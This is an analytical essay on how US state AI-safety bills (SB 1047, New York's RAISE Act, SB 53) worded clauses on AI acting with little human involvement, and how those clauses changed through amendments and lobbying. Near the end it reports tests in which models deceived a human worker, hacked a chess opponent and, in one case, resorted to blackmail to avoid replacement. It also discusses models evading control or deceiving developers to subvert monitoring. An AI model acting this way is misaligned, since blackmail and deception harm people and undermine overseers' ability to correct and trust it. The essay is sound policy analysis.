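Calvin explained the change with the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, access to the developer's model did not help. The developer would not be liable under ordinary tort law, and the amendment was meant to follow that rule.

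When a covered model commits a crime by itself, it has caused the harm, so the words "materially enabled" hardly matter. They matter more when other software is involved. The clause refers to conduct by "an artificial intelligence model", which need not be a covered model. If a covered model wrote and trained a small program that then stole from banks without supervision, the clause would cover the program's conduct, and the covered model would have materially enabled it. The bill also required a developer's testing procedure to address whether a model could be used to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm.

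Two exclusions limit which harms count. The first excludes harm from a covered model combined with other software if the covered model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause the harm. If an agent used a covered model only to write polite emails, while a separate program chose victims and moved their money, the model's developer could fairly say that the model contributed nothing material. The second excludes harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. This would rarely help the developer when an unmodified model commits the crime, since the model could not have acted if nobody had created it.

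Calvin also said that the exclusion for publicly available information refers to an "ordinary person" to stop developers from using the exclusion for material that only specialists can find or use. He gave the example of expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon, which would still count as a critical harm.

This exclusion has little to do with most of what the autonomous-conduct clause describes. A false payment instruction, for example, is a model output, but nobody could have looked it up in a library. The exclusion could matter for aiding and abetting. If a model's whole contribution to a burglary was to explain how a common lock works, the developer could point out that many books contain the same explanation.

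The ban on release also depended on the link between a covered model and the harm. In the committee's June summary, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. In the final text, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable one. The change from "can" to "will" shifts the focus from what the model is able to do to what is likely to happen once safeguards are in place.

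The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for developers, and confined civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. If a model might commit crimes by itself, its developer therefore had to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take, rather than give an assurance about behaviour that the developer might be unable to predict.

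### Who asked for the new wording?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the best-documented influence on the August amendments. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. The company mainly objected that the state could sue a developer for an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. It wanted a law that left developers to write their own protocols and made them share liability if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe.

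Only one item on Anthropic's list concerned the definition of critical harm. The company asked lawmakers to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and to remove what it called a "vague catch-all" provision. Lawmakers did neither. The final definition still includes the catch-all, and none of its three exclusions mentions the military.

Anthropic named "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways" as one of two catastrophic risks that it took very seriously, the other being large-scale misuse, but it did not ask for different wording in the autonomous-conduct clause. It wrote that no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist's attack, but that AI developers should answer for what their models do, because an AI system can in principle be trained to avoid destructive behaviour and whoever trains it has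 a duty to try. That is a good argument for having such a clause, but it doesn't address how little human involvement the clause should require.

Lawmakers accepted much of the rest of the list. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and the rule on uniform prices, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed," Wiener said in a statement to TechCrunch, adding that he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

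On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the company's own proposal and the original version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. He still had concerns about audits, court orders issued before any harm had occurred, identity checks on cloud customers, short reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules, but he did not mention the definition of critical harm. He was describing the bill as it had left the Appropriations Committee, so his letter is not evidence of the company's view on anything added on 22 August.

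Weak evidence suggests that the phrase did not come from Anthropic. The company obtained many other changes that month, but it itemised its requests in detail, down to the treatment of contractors, and did not include these words.

Andreessen Horowitz devoted a whole section of its letter of 2 August to vagueness. The firm objected to undefined words in the definition of artificial intelligence, including "outputs", "influence" and "environments", and to the standard of "reasonable assurance". It did not object to the clause on human involvement, however that clause was worded at the time.

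The firm also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. It wanted lawmakers to penalise bad conduct instead of regulating the technology. This argument is weakest where the autonomous-conduct clause applies, because criminal law punishes people and companies. If a model steals without human direction, there may be no person who had the intent the crime requires.

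Other opponents focused on whether California should regulate these models at all. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

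In Congress, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also objected, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August. They acknowledged that the latest amendments had added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying construct. Such broad objections would have applied whether the clause said "autonomously" or "limited human oversight".

Calvin attributed the August amendments in general to "productive conversations with industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". He explained the purpose of "materially enabled" and the "ordinary person" test but did not identify who had asked for them. The human-involvement phrase is not explained or attributed to anyone in his overview, in Anthropic's two letters or in Andreessen Horowitz's. If anyone explained it publicly at the time, the explanation is most likely in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's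 analysis or the testimony at its 2 July hearing.

The rewritten clause replaced an undefined adverb with something closer to a factual test, and an assumed state of mind with a list of the mental states that criminal law uses. Both changes suggest that a lawyer was considering how a court would apply the clause, although this is only an inference from the text.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates his veto to 29 September.

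Newsom could only accept or reject the bill as a whole, so his veto alone is not evidence that he disliked the clause. The following year's bill, SB 53, reused the phrase but replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

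## How did New York's RAISE Act word the same harm in 2025?

New York's bill used California's word, "limited", until 9 June 2025, when "no meaningful" replaced it three days before the bill passed. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced A6453 in the Assembly on 5 March, with a clause on autonomous conduct that covered a model acting "with limited human intervention". Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S6953 on 27 March, and the Senate's A print of that bill has the same phrase. The B print, which both houses passed on 12 June, has "no meaningful human intervention".

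Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates the Assembly's A version to 16 May and its B version to 9 June. PolicyRisk dates the Senate's A version to 3 June, and Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's B version to 9 June. The phrase therefore changed within six days in the Senate. It could have changed earlier in the Assembly only if the two A versions differed, which is unlikely because companion bills with the same letter normally share a text. The B versions do share a text, as the copy in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) confirms.

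These different prints explain why Hunton and Morgan Lewis gave different phrases. Morgan Lewis also put the casualty threshold at "more than 100 people", although it is "one hundred or more" in the March, A and B texts. It was easy to use the wrong print by mistake, because the bill's main page on the New York State Senate's website still displayed the A print as late as January 2026.

| | A6453, 5 March | S6953-A, 3 June | B prints, 9 June |
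|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "limited human intervention" | the same | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Developer's activities that count | "creation, use, storage, or release" | the same | "use, storage, or release" |
| When harm done by another person counts | the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" | the same | a three-part test of cause, foreseeability and prevention |
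| Is a critical harm itself a safety incident? | not listed | not listed | yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing | $10 million and $30 million | the same as in the A print |

### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

New York kept only "intervention" from SB 1047's "oversight, intervention, or supervision". Under New York's wording, an agent's conduct clearly meets the condition if an employee watches its trades all day but never stops one, because watching is not intervening.

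The 9 June change narrowed the clause in most cases. Suppose a user tells an agent to raise money for a company, then checks in every two weeks and crosses a few names off the agent's list of people to approach. The agent raises the money by fraud. The March clause covers the fraud because the user intervened only a little. Under the B print, the developer could argue that choosing the targets was a meaningful intervention, even though the agent did nearly all the work alone.

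The new phrase may cover more in some cases. If an employee clicks "approve" on a thousand payments a day without reading them, a developer could have argued under the old phrase that this was more than "limited" intervention, but it would be much harder to argue that it was meaningful.

Neither version settles whether the original instruction counts as an intervention. To intervene ordinarily means to step into something already under way, so if a user told an agent to defraud pensioners and then left it alone for a month, the agent would probably still be acting without intervention. A developer would reply that the instruction counts because it was the most meaningful thing any human did. If a court agreed, the clause would cover only crimes that nobody had requested.

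### Which crimes count

The rest of the clause is close enough to SB 1047's to show that it came from that bill. Both texts describe "conduct" that "acts", a grammatical slip that two sets of drafters are unlikely to have made independently. Both cover crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", along with soliciting or aiding and abetting those crimes. New York replaced the reference to California's Penal Code with one to its own Penal Law.

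The list of mental states fits New York less well. The Penal Law recognises four: intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. A court would probably treat criminal negligence as gross negligence, since the Penal Law defines it as a gross deviation from reasonable care. Knowledge is harder to fit in. New York makes it a crime to "knowingly" use someone's computer without authorisation, and read literally, the clause omits such crimes. A judge might reject that reading, because it would be odd to cover reckless crimes but not knowing ones.

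The clause also omits crimes defined outside the Penal Law. The Martin Act, New York's main securities fraud statute, is in the General Business Law, where the RAISE Act would also go. A very large securities fraud might still qualify as larceny or a scheme to defraud under the Penal Law.

New York left out SB 1047's separate requirement that the conduct result in bodily harm or damage to or loss of property. It relied instead on the overall threshold of harm, which includes damages to "rights in money or property". If a model bribed officials to cancel a company's contracts, and the company lost rights worth more than $1 billion, the New York clause could cover the bribery without a dispute over whether lost contracts count as lost property.

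New York copied the words on mental states, so it also left open whether the model itself must have something like intent. The RAISE Act has no definition that would help a court decide.

### How much harm, and who caused it

The RAISE Act replaced SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties" with the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It also raised the financial threshold from $500 million to $1 billion and left out SB 1047's inflation adjustment.

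The bill did not define "serious injury", which left some uncertainty about which injuries counted. New York's Insurance Law uses the same term for car accidents and includes any fracture, whereas the Penal Law's "serious physical injury" requires much graver harm. If a model crashed a city's trains and a hundred people each broke an arm, the Attorney General could cite the Insurance Law to argue that the injuries were serious, and the developer could cite the Penal Law to argue that they were not.

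The bill also had no rule about adding up losses and did not require the harm to come from one incident, so the Attorney General could have argued that a million thefts of $1,000 each by copies of one model together reached the threshold.

The RAISE Act combined SB 1047's two rules on causation, one about the model and one about the developer's own activities. In the March and A texts, a large developer had to have caused the harm, or materially enabled it, by creating, using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The B print dropped "creation" from the list of activities.

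This deletion matters most for harm during training. Suppose a half-trained model breaks out of the computers it runs on and shuts down a hospital network. The developer could argue that it was still creating the model and had neither used nor released it. The Attorney General's best answer would be that running a model is using it, or that keeping it on insecure machines is "storage".

New York's bill also covered fewer companies. As ASIS International noted, citing TechCrunch, it did not hold companies responsible for critical harms if they only further trained existing frontier models. SB 1047 would have covered such companies if they had spent more than $10 million on the training. Under New York's bill, if one company retrained another's model and the retrained model stole $1 billion, only the original developer could be held responsible, and only if its own activities had materially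 enabled the theft.

### Two kinds of disaster instead of four

The RAISE Act kept SB 1047's items on weapons of mass destruction and on crimes by a model acting largely alone. It dropped the items on cyberattacks and comparable harms.

This made the human-involvement phrase much more important. An attack on the power grid, which SB 1047 covered even if a person directed the model, now counted only if it met the autonomous-conduct clause. If hackers had directed a model through every step of an attack that caused a $5 billion blackout, the definition would not have covered it, because their intervention would clearly have been meaningful. The definition might have covered the attack if the hackers had launched the model and left it to run unattended.

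So the bill dealt with people's misuse of AI almost entirely through the item on weapons. Changing "limited" to "no meaningful" then removed some cases where a person and a model commit the crime together.

IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* lists acting "without meaningful human intervention" and helping a person commit "a foreseeable crime" as if each were a kind of critical harm. In the bill, acting without meaningful human intervention is only one of two conditions that the same conduct must meet. Foreseeability comes from a separate rule that limits a developer's responsibility.

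### When another person does the harm

That rule concerns an "intervening human actor", someone who comes between the developer and the harm, such as a terrorist who uses the model. In the March text, harm done by such a person counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". This was a substantive test, though MultiState's *The RAISE Act* presented it as a clarification. It resembled the "significantly more difficult" test that a California committee had proposed removing from SB 1047 a year earlier. New York applied its test only to harm done by people, so it avoided the problem of the robot with a knife.

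The B print replaced this test with three requirements, all of which must be met:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These ideas come from the law on accidents and defective products, and they protect developers more than the March test did. Suppose a thief steals a model and uses it to make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. The March test required only that having the model made the attack substantially easier. Under the June version, the state would also have to show that the developer could reasonably have stopped the thief, and that such an attack was a probable consequence of what the developer did. The word "probable"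 makes the second point hard to prove, because a developer may well foresee that somebody will try to steal its model but is much less likely to foresee that the thief will probably make a weapon.

The rule hardly affects the autonomous-conduct clause when a model acts entirely alone, because no person intervenes. It would matter if a model hired a man over the internet to burn down a warehouse. The clause covers soliciting a crime, but the man would inflict the harm, so the three requirements would apply.

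It could also matter if a thief removed a stolen model's safeguards, released it and had nothing more to do with it. The model's later crimes would involve no meaningful human intervention, so they would fall within the clause. But the developer would argue that the thief was an intervening actor who had inflicted the harm by releasing the model. The bill uses "intervening" and "intervention" a few lines apart without explaining how they relate.

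The B print made a related change to the section on penalties, allowing a developer to argue in court that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. The A print had no such provision. The B print also deleted the A print's rule cancelling contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

### The duty to report a model that acts unasked

All three texts list nearly the same four kinds of safety incident that the California committee had proposed for SB 1047 in June 2024. The first is a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the last is unauthorised use.

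The RAISE Act required an incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", while the California committee's proposal required the incident itself to increase the risk. Suppose a developer asks a model to tidy some files, and the model tries to copy itself to an outside server but the network blocks it. The attempt may not have made a disaster any more likely, but it does suggest that the danger was greater than the developer had thought, so New York's wording covers it more clearly.

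Because the reporting trigger refers to critical harm, narrowing that term also reduced what developers had to report. The effect on the first kind of incident was probably small, since a model doing things nobody asked for is good evidence that it might one day commit a crime with nobody intervening. The change made more difference to unauthorised use. If a developer caught an intruder using its model to plan a cyberattack that he would direct himself, the incident would not indicate a risk of critical harm as the B print defined it, unless it also showed a risk involving weapons or a model acting alone.

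The first drafts required reports of events that pointed to a disaster but did not list the disaster itself. The B print corrected this by adding any "known incidence of critical harm". The March draft sent reports to the Attorney General and the A print sent them to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, before the B print settled on both.

The drafters had also addressed models acting alone before they amended the clause itself. The March text did not mention evading control. The A print added a requirement that a developer's safety protocol describe how its tests assess whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, and the B print kept that requirement.

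### Who shaped the text

Bores and Gounardes are formally responsible for the wording. They most likely filed the B print's new phrase, since a bill's sponsor normally submits amendments of this kind in New York, but that doesn't establish who thought of it. The bill also gained co-sponsors, who support a bill but seldom write it. Bores was the only sponsor named on the March text, while AGORA's copy of the B print lists 41 Assembly members. The Senate's version lists 13 senators, including at least one Republican, Anthony Palumbo.

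Gounardes' public case for the bill was mainly about misuse by people. In a statement published by the New York State Senate with a link to the B print, he said the largest companies should have a safety plan "so their products aren't used to hurt people". The statement's background section included a warning about AI "in the wrong hands". Both remarks fit the item on weapons better than the clause on models acting with hardly any human direction.

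Supporters also argued that the bill asked little of AI companies. IAPP quotes the defence that New York was "holding them to even less than what they promised", referring to the companies' own safety commitments. This argument concerns the burden of the whole bill and would apply equally to either version of the clause.

Opponents complained, among other things, that the bill had passed without a public hearing. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the text that passed, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill had been public for months, that lawmakers had debated it on the floor, and that New York bills do not usually get hearings. If he is right about hearings, this explains why changes of wording are harder to trace in New York than in California, where witnesses testify and committee staff publish an analysis. The sponsors later complained about tech lobbyists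 and venture capitalists, but without connecting any of them to this phrase.

The B print also removed annual outside audits, whistleblower protections, and duties on companies about to train their first frontier model. It set a minimum cost of $5 million for "distilled" models, which are trained on a larger model's output. Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, as did the new tests for harm done by other people. The words "no meaningful" fit that pattern, so they may have been a concession to companies or to lawmakers with doubts. They may also have been the sponsors' own attempt to confine the clause to models that truly act alone.

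New York's constitution offers a simpler explanation for the date. It requires a bill to be on lawmakers' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. The 9 June print was therefore about the last chance to change the wording before the votes on 12 June. If a sponsor explained the change, it was most likely in that day's floor debate.

### Did New York use "no meaningful" before California?

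New York dropped the phrase "limited human intervention" before California did. The RAISE Act's B print, dated 9 June 2025, no longer had it, but SB 53 still did in its version of 8 July. Both bills had used the single noun "intervention" where SB 1047 used three nouns.

California may have taken "no meaningful" from New York. The RAISE Act was public and had already passed, so anyone working on SB 53 could have read it. But campaigners against autonomous weapons had been calling for "meaningful human control" for more than a decade, so drafters in the two states could have chosen the same adjective independently. A letter, or an account from someone who worked on both bills, would be much stronger evidence of borrowing than the order of events.

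## How did SB 53 move from “limited” to “no meaningful” human oversight?

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 covered serious crimes that a model committed "with limited human intervention". By 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, the phrase had become "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Between those dates, a coalition led by CalChamber objected specifically to the old phrase. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists narrower definitions among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". These objections are the best-documented explanation for the change, although no known letter or statement proposed the new wording.

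### The early bill and "critical risk"

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. LegiScan lists three amended Senate versions, dated 27 February, 27 March and 23 May. No senator voted against any of them, in committee or on the floor.

The early bill used the term "critical risk" for the danger that employees could report. The term remains by accident in the summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the Assembly's floor vote in September, which still describes protection for an employee who discloses that a developer's activities "pose a critical risk". In July the Chamber of Progress, a tech trade association, was likewise still attacking a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although the bill by then counted computing operations instead.

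It is unclear whether SB 53's earlier definition of critical risk said "limited". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out only the definitions that replaced it. The Senate prints would show the earlier wording. The February print matters most because New York's RAISE Act, which initially said "limited human intervention", appeared six days later. If the February print already had those words, California did not copy them from New York's bill.

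### What the governor's experts recommended

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The group favoured transparency about how developers assess and reduce risks, evaluations by outsiders, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted to require developers to report incidents and let users report them voluntarily.

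A press release from Wiener's office quotes the group's finding that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown since its draft report in March. The group also warned, in a passage the committee's staff quoted, that capable systems may become deceptive and get around the mechanisms meant to oversee them.

However, none of the passages that Wiener, the sponsors or the staff quoted defines a catastrophe, lists crimes or proposes a test of human involvement. The passages support having a clause on autonomous conduct but give no reason to prefer either "limited" or "no meaningful" over the other.

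The group's recommendation on "marginal risk" bears most directly on the clause. It advised lawmakers to ask whether foundation models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee's staff argued that the dangers listed in SB 53 met this test. They wrote that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting" and so might commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not.

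CalChamber and its allies cited the same recommendation in opposing the bill. They argued that existing software could help with a cyberattack or commit a crime with limited human intervention, so the definition covered more than the risks unique to advanced AI.

Their objection had merit, since ransomware can encrypt a hospital's files without anyone directing each step. But a stricter phrase about human involvement does little to answer it, because ordinary malware, such as a worm that spreads with no supervision, can meet even the strictest test of autonomy. A frontier model differs from a worm mainly in how many kinds of task it can do without a person programming each one, and neither phrase measures that.

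### The text of 8 July

Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed the July amendments as a way to turn the working group's recommendations into law. The amendments made SB 53 a transparency bill for the largest developers and replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that the bill did not make developers liable for harm done by their models, which SB 1047 would have done.

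The new definition had two parts. "Catastrophic risk" set the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a "dangerous capability". A separate definition listed the dangerous capabilities, which were a model's capacity to:

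- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "conduct or assist in a cyberattack";
- commit extortion, theft ("including theft by deception") or a "serious or violent felony", in each case "with limited human intervention";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The phrase about human involvement applied only to the third item. A separate item covered cyberattacks, whether the model helped a human hacker or attacked on its own.

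SB 53's wording on felonies resembled what the same Assembly committee proposed for SB 1047 in 2024, but SB 53 named theft and extortion separately, so large thefts clearly counted.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's reference to crimes requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" and named specific crimes instead. This made the clause shorter and easier to apply, but left open whether the model itself must have something like a guilty mind.

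### What the committee changed in July

The committee approved SB 53 on 16 July with amendments that Wiener had accepted, and the amended bill was printed the next day. As with SB 1047, the staff analysis runs deleted and inserted words together, as in "more than 100 50 people". Removing the deleted words shows that three well-known features of the final law date from July, seven weeks before the final rewrite.

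The first of these is the casualty threshold, which fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, widening the definition for every kind of catastrophe. The staff explained most of the committee's major amendments at length but did not mention this one. They seem to have included it among the "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although halving the threshold was a substantive change. CalChamber's coalition is unlikely to have asked for it, since the coalition was complaining that the definition was already too broad.

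The committee also shortened the list of crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft. Because the new list named murder and assault, readers no longer had to check the sentencing lists to see what counted as a "serious or violent felony". The change also removed crimes such as arson and kidnapping, though a fatal arson might still count as murder. As a clean-up, the committee replaced "theft by deception" with "theft by false pretense", the term California law uses.

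The wording on financial harm changed from damage to "rights in money or property" to damage to, or loss of, property. The committee also defined "property" to include intangible property, which would normally cover money in a bank account, so removing the word "money" probably narrowed the clause less than it seems to. The words "loss of" make it clearer that theft counts, since stolen property need not be damaged. The change may still have excluded some purely financial harm, such as profits a factory loses while its computers are down.

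The committee kept the phrase "limited human intervention," but its amendments made the phrase matter more by attaching new duties directly to dangerous capabilities. A developer would have had to publish the thresholds it used to decide whether a model had such a capability, say whether a new model had reached them, and report to the Attorney General the first time one did.

These duties could have applied before a catastrophe was likely. For instance, a developer might have found in testing that a model could steal money with little human help, but judged that its safeguards made a billion-dollar theft very unlikely. Under the July amendments, the developer would still have had to disclose that the model had reached the threshold. The staff said Google and OpenAI already published this kind of information about their models.

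The definition of catastrophic risk would also have affected fines. Under the committee's amendments, a developer that knowingly broke the law would have faced a fine of up to $1 million if the violation created a material risk of death or serious physical injury, or a catastrophic risk. Each later violation of that kind could have brought a fine of up to $10 million. The San Francisco Public Press described $10 million as the figure in the "original draft", but the 8 July text had left the amounts blank.

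### The September rewrite

SB 53 then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which passed it with amendments on 29 August. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was at its strongest when it reached that committee, which decides in secret which bills will go forward. The Legislature published the amended bill on 2 September, and the Assembly amended it again on the floor on 5 September.

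CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summary of each version, which helps separate the two sets of changes. The 2 September summary omits the outside audits that the committee had added in July, but still describes a "large developer" with a "safety and security protocol". The 5 September summary is the first to use "frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". The final clause refers to a "frontier model", so it most likely took its present form on 5 September, though the words "no meaningful" could still have entered the bill on 2 September.

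Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, opened a second hearing on 11 September. She said the bill had returned because it was "substantially amended" on the floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each.

| | 8 July | Committee amendments, 16–17 July | 5 September |
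|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "limited human intervention" | the same | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Cyberattacks | conducting or assisting, with no limit on human involvement | the same | conducting only, and subject to the human-involvement phrase |
| Crimes | extortion, theft, or a "serious or violent felony" | murder, assault, extortion or theft | the same |
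| Deaths or serious injuries | more than 100 | more than 50 | the same |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | damage to "rights in money or property" | damage to, or loss of, property | the same, but not loss in the value of equity |
| Adding up harm | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | the same | "a single incident" |
| Place of the list | "dangerous capability" | the same | within "catastrophic risk" |

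The rewrite dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term and moved its contents into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The listed items changed from things a model could do to things a model is "doing" during the incident. Developers now had to publish thresholds only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". This gave a developer more room to leave a model's ability to steal out of its published framework if the model was very unlikely to cause a billion-dollar loss.

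The September analysis lists this merger among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The floor analysis has almost the same list of amendments but gives no reason for them.

In July, SB 53 covered a model that helped a criminal gang or a foreign government break into a power company. From September, it covered a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human involvement. This change probably excluded more real-world danger than any other change to the definition.

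The change fits poorly with the reasons given for the bill. The September analysis still warned that "state-sponsored actors" could use AI for large attacks on critical infrastructure, a threat that involves people directing a model. The California Legislature's findings in the final text still list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks.

The working group had also drawn attention to AI that helps hackers, quoting Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyber capabilities. Google was watching for a model that could "significantly assist" with serious attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Such assistance does not by itself meet the definition in SB 53's final wording, which is narrower on this point than Google's own.

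Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" made it harder to count many small losses together. The July text would probably have treated a coordinated series of thefts as one scheme. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have to argue that the whole series was a single incident.

The September amendments also added SB 53's exclusions, which the September analysis groups with the other concessions to opponents. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for public information, so SB 53's drafters may simply have reused it.

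### What the new phrase means

The new phrase narrows the July wording in two ways. First, the change from "limited" to "no meaningful" has the same effect as in New York's bill. Even a small amount of human involvement can take a crime outside the clause if it made a real difference.

The final wording narrows the clause further by adding "oversight" and "supervision" to "intervention", the only term in the July version and in New York's. Because "no" comes before all three nouns, the natural reading is that all three must be absent. A developer therefore needs to show only one meaningful kind of human involvement to argue that the clause does not apply.

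SB 1047 used the same nouns but left the "or" between them ambiguous. SB 53's negative wording favours the reading better for developers.

As in New York, the word "meaningful" helps the state when human involvement is only a formality. For example, if a model shows its supervisor false records, the Attorney General could argue that the supervision was not meaningful, even if the supervisor checked the records often.

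AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarised the new item as "Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft". "Autonomous" is, in effect, the word SB 1047 began with. The summary is a fair shorthand, but it leaves out whether human oversight of the model was meaningful, which a court would have to decide.

Another September amendment narrowed the protection that the definition gives whistleblowers. The July version of SB 53 protected employees who reasonably believed that their company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final text requires a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. A model likely to steal $2 billion could pose a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety, so an employee who warned about it might not have this protection. An employee who reported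 a violation of the act would still be protected.

The rewrite also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The September analysis notes that this leaves out auditors and "red-teamers", who look for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it. They may be among the first to see a model act without supervision.

### How loss of control and deception became reportable

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. SB 53's July text had no such item. It listed two more specific events instead:

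- loss of control of a model that caused death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The other two incidents were unauthorised access to a model's weights, including copying or changing them, and harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised. Loss of control and deception did not have to involve one of the listed crimes, and the human-involvement phrase did not apply to them. A developer would have had to report serious deception even if it harmed nobody.

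The reason for choosing these two events is only partly documented. Secure AI Project, another sponsor of the bill, wrote that SB 53 addressed the risks identified by the working group, including loss of control, and praised the bill's "tightly defined" incidents. The working group's warning about deceptive systems that circumvent oversight closely resembles the item on deception. However, the committee's staff quoted that warning to justify reports on companies' internal use of models, not to explain the definition of an incident.

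The July analysis illustrates the behaviour the staff had in mind with tests in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a worker would solve an anti-bot puzzle for it, and in which models cheated at chess by hacking their opponent. The staff found an Anthropic experiment more troubling. Researchers let a Claude 4 model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail. In July the staff wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but in September they changed this to "indicated an intent" to do so.

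Blackmail is a form of extortion, one of the crimes in the autonomous-conduct clause, but an experiment like Anthropic's would probably not have been reportable under either version. The test did not cause the required kind of harm, and the item on deception excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. This exclusion means that companies don't have to report the results of tests they run to find problems, but a company might also use it to avoid reporting a real incident by describing the incident as part of an evaluation.

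The July committee added a fifth incident, a model's reaching one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time. The September amendments removed it and narrowed three of the others:

| Incident | 8 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or copying or changing of, weights | any unauthorised case | only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | death, bodily injury or financial damage | death or bodily injury |
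| Deception of the developer | any use to subvert controls or monitoring outside a test | must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

According to the September analysis, these changes limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". However, a developer must report deception that shows enough additional risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

The effect was greatest for theft. If an agent escaped its developer's control and stole $10 million, the July text would have required a report because the loss of control had caused financial damage. The final text requires one only if the episode also involves death, injury or reportable deception, because the theft alone is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

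Adding catastrophic risk to the item on deception also tied that item to the new human-involvement phrase, but this probably has little practical effect. A model that deceives its developer to avoid monitoring may well be close to evading control, which counts toward catastrophic risk whether or not the phrase is met.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The committee's staff, summarising the *International AI Safety Report*, described it as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". By that description, most conduct covered by the autonomous-conduct clause would also be a loss of control. On a stricter reading, a developer loses control only if it tries to stop a model and cannot, so an unsupervised agent that could have been switched off at any moment would not count as a loss of control.

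### Who wanted the change?

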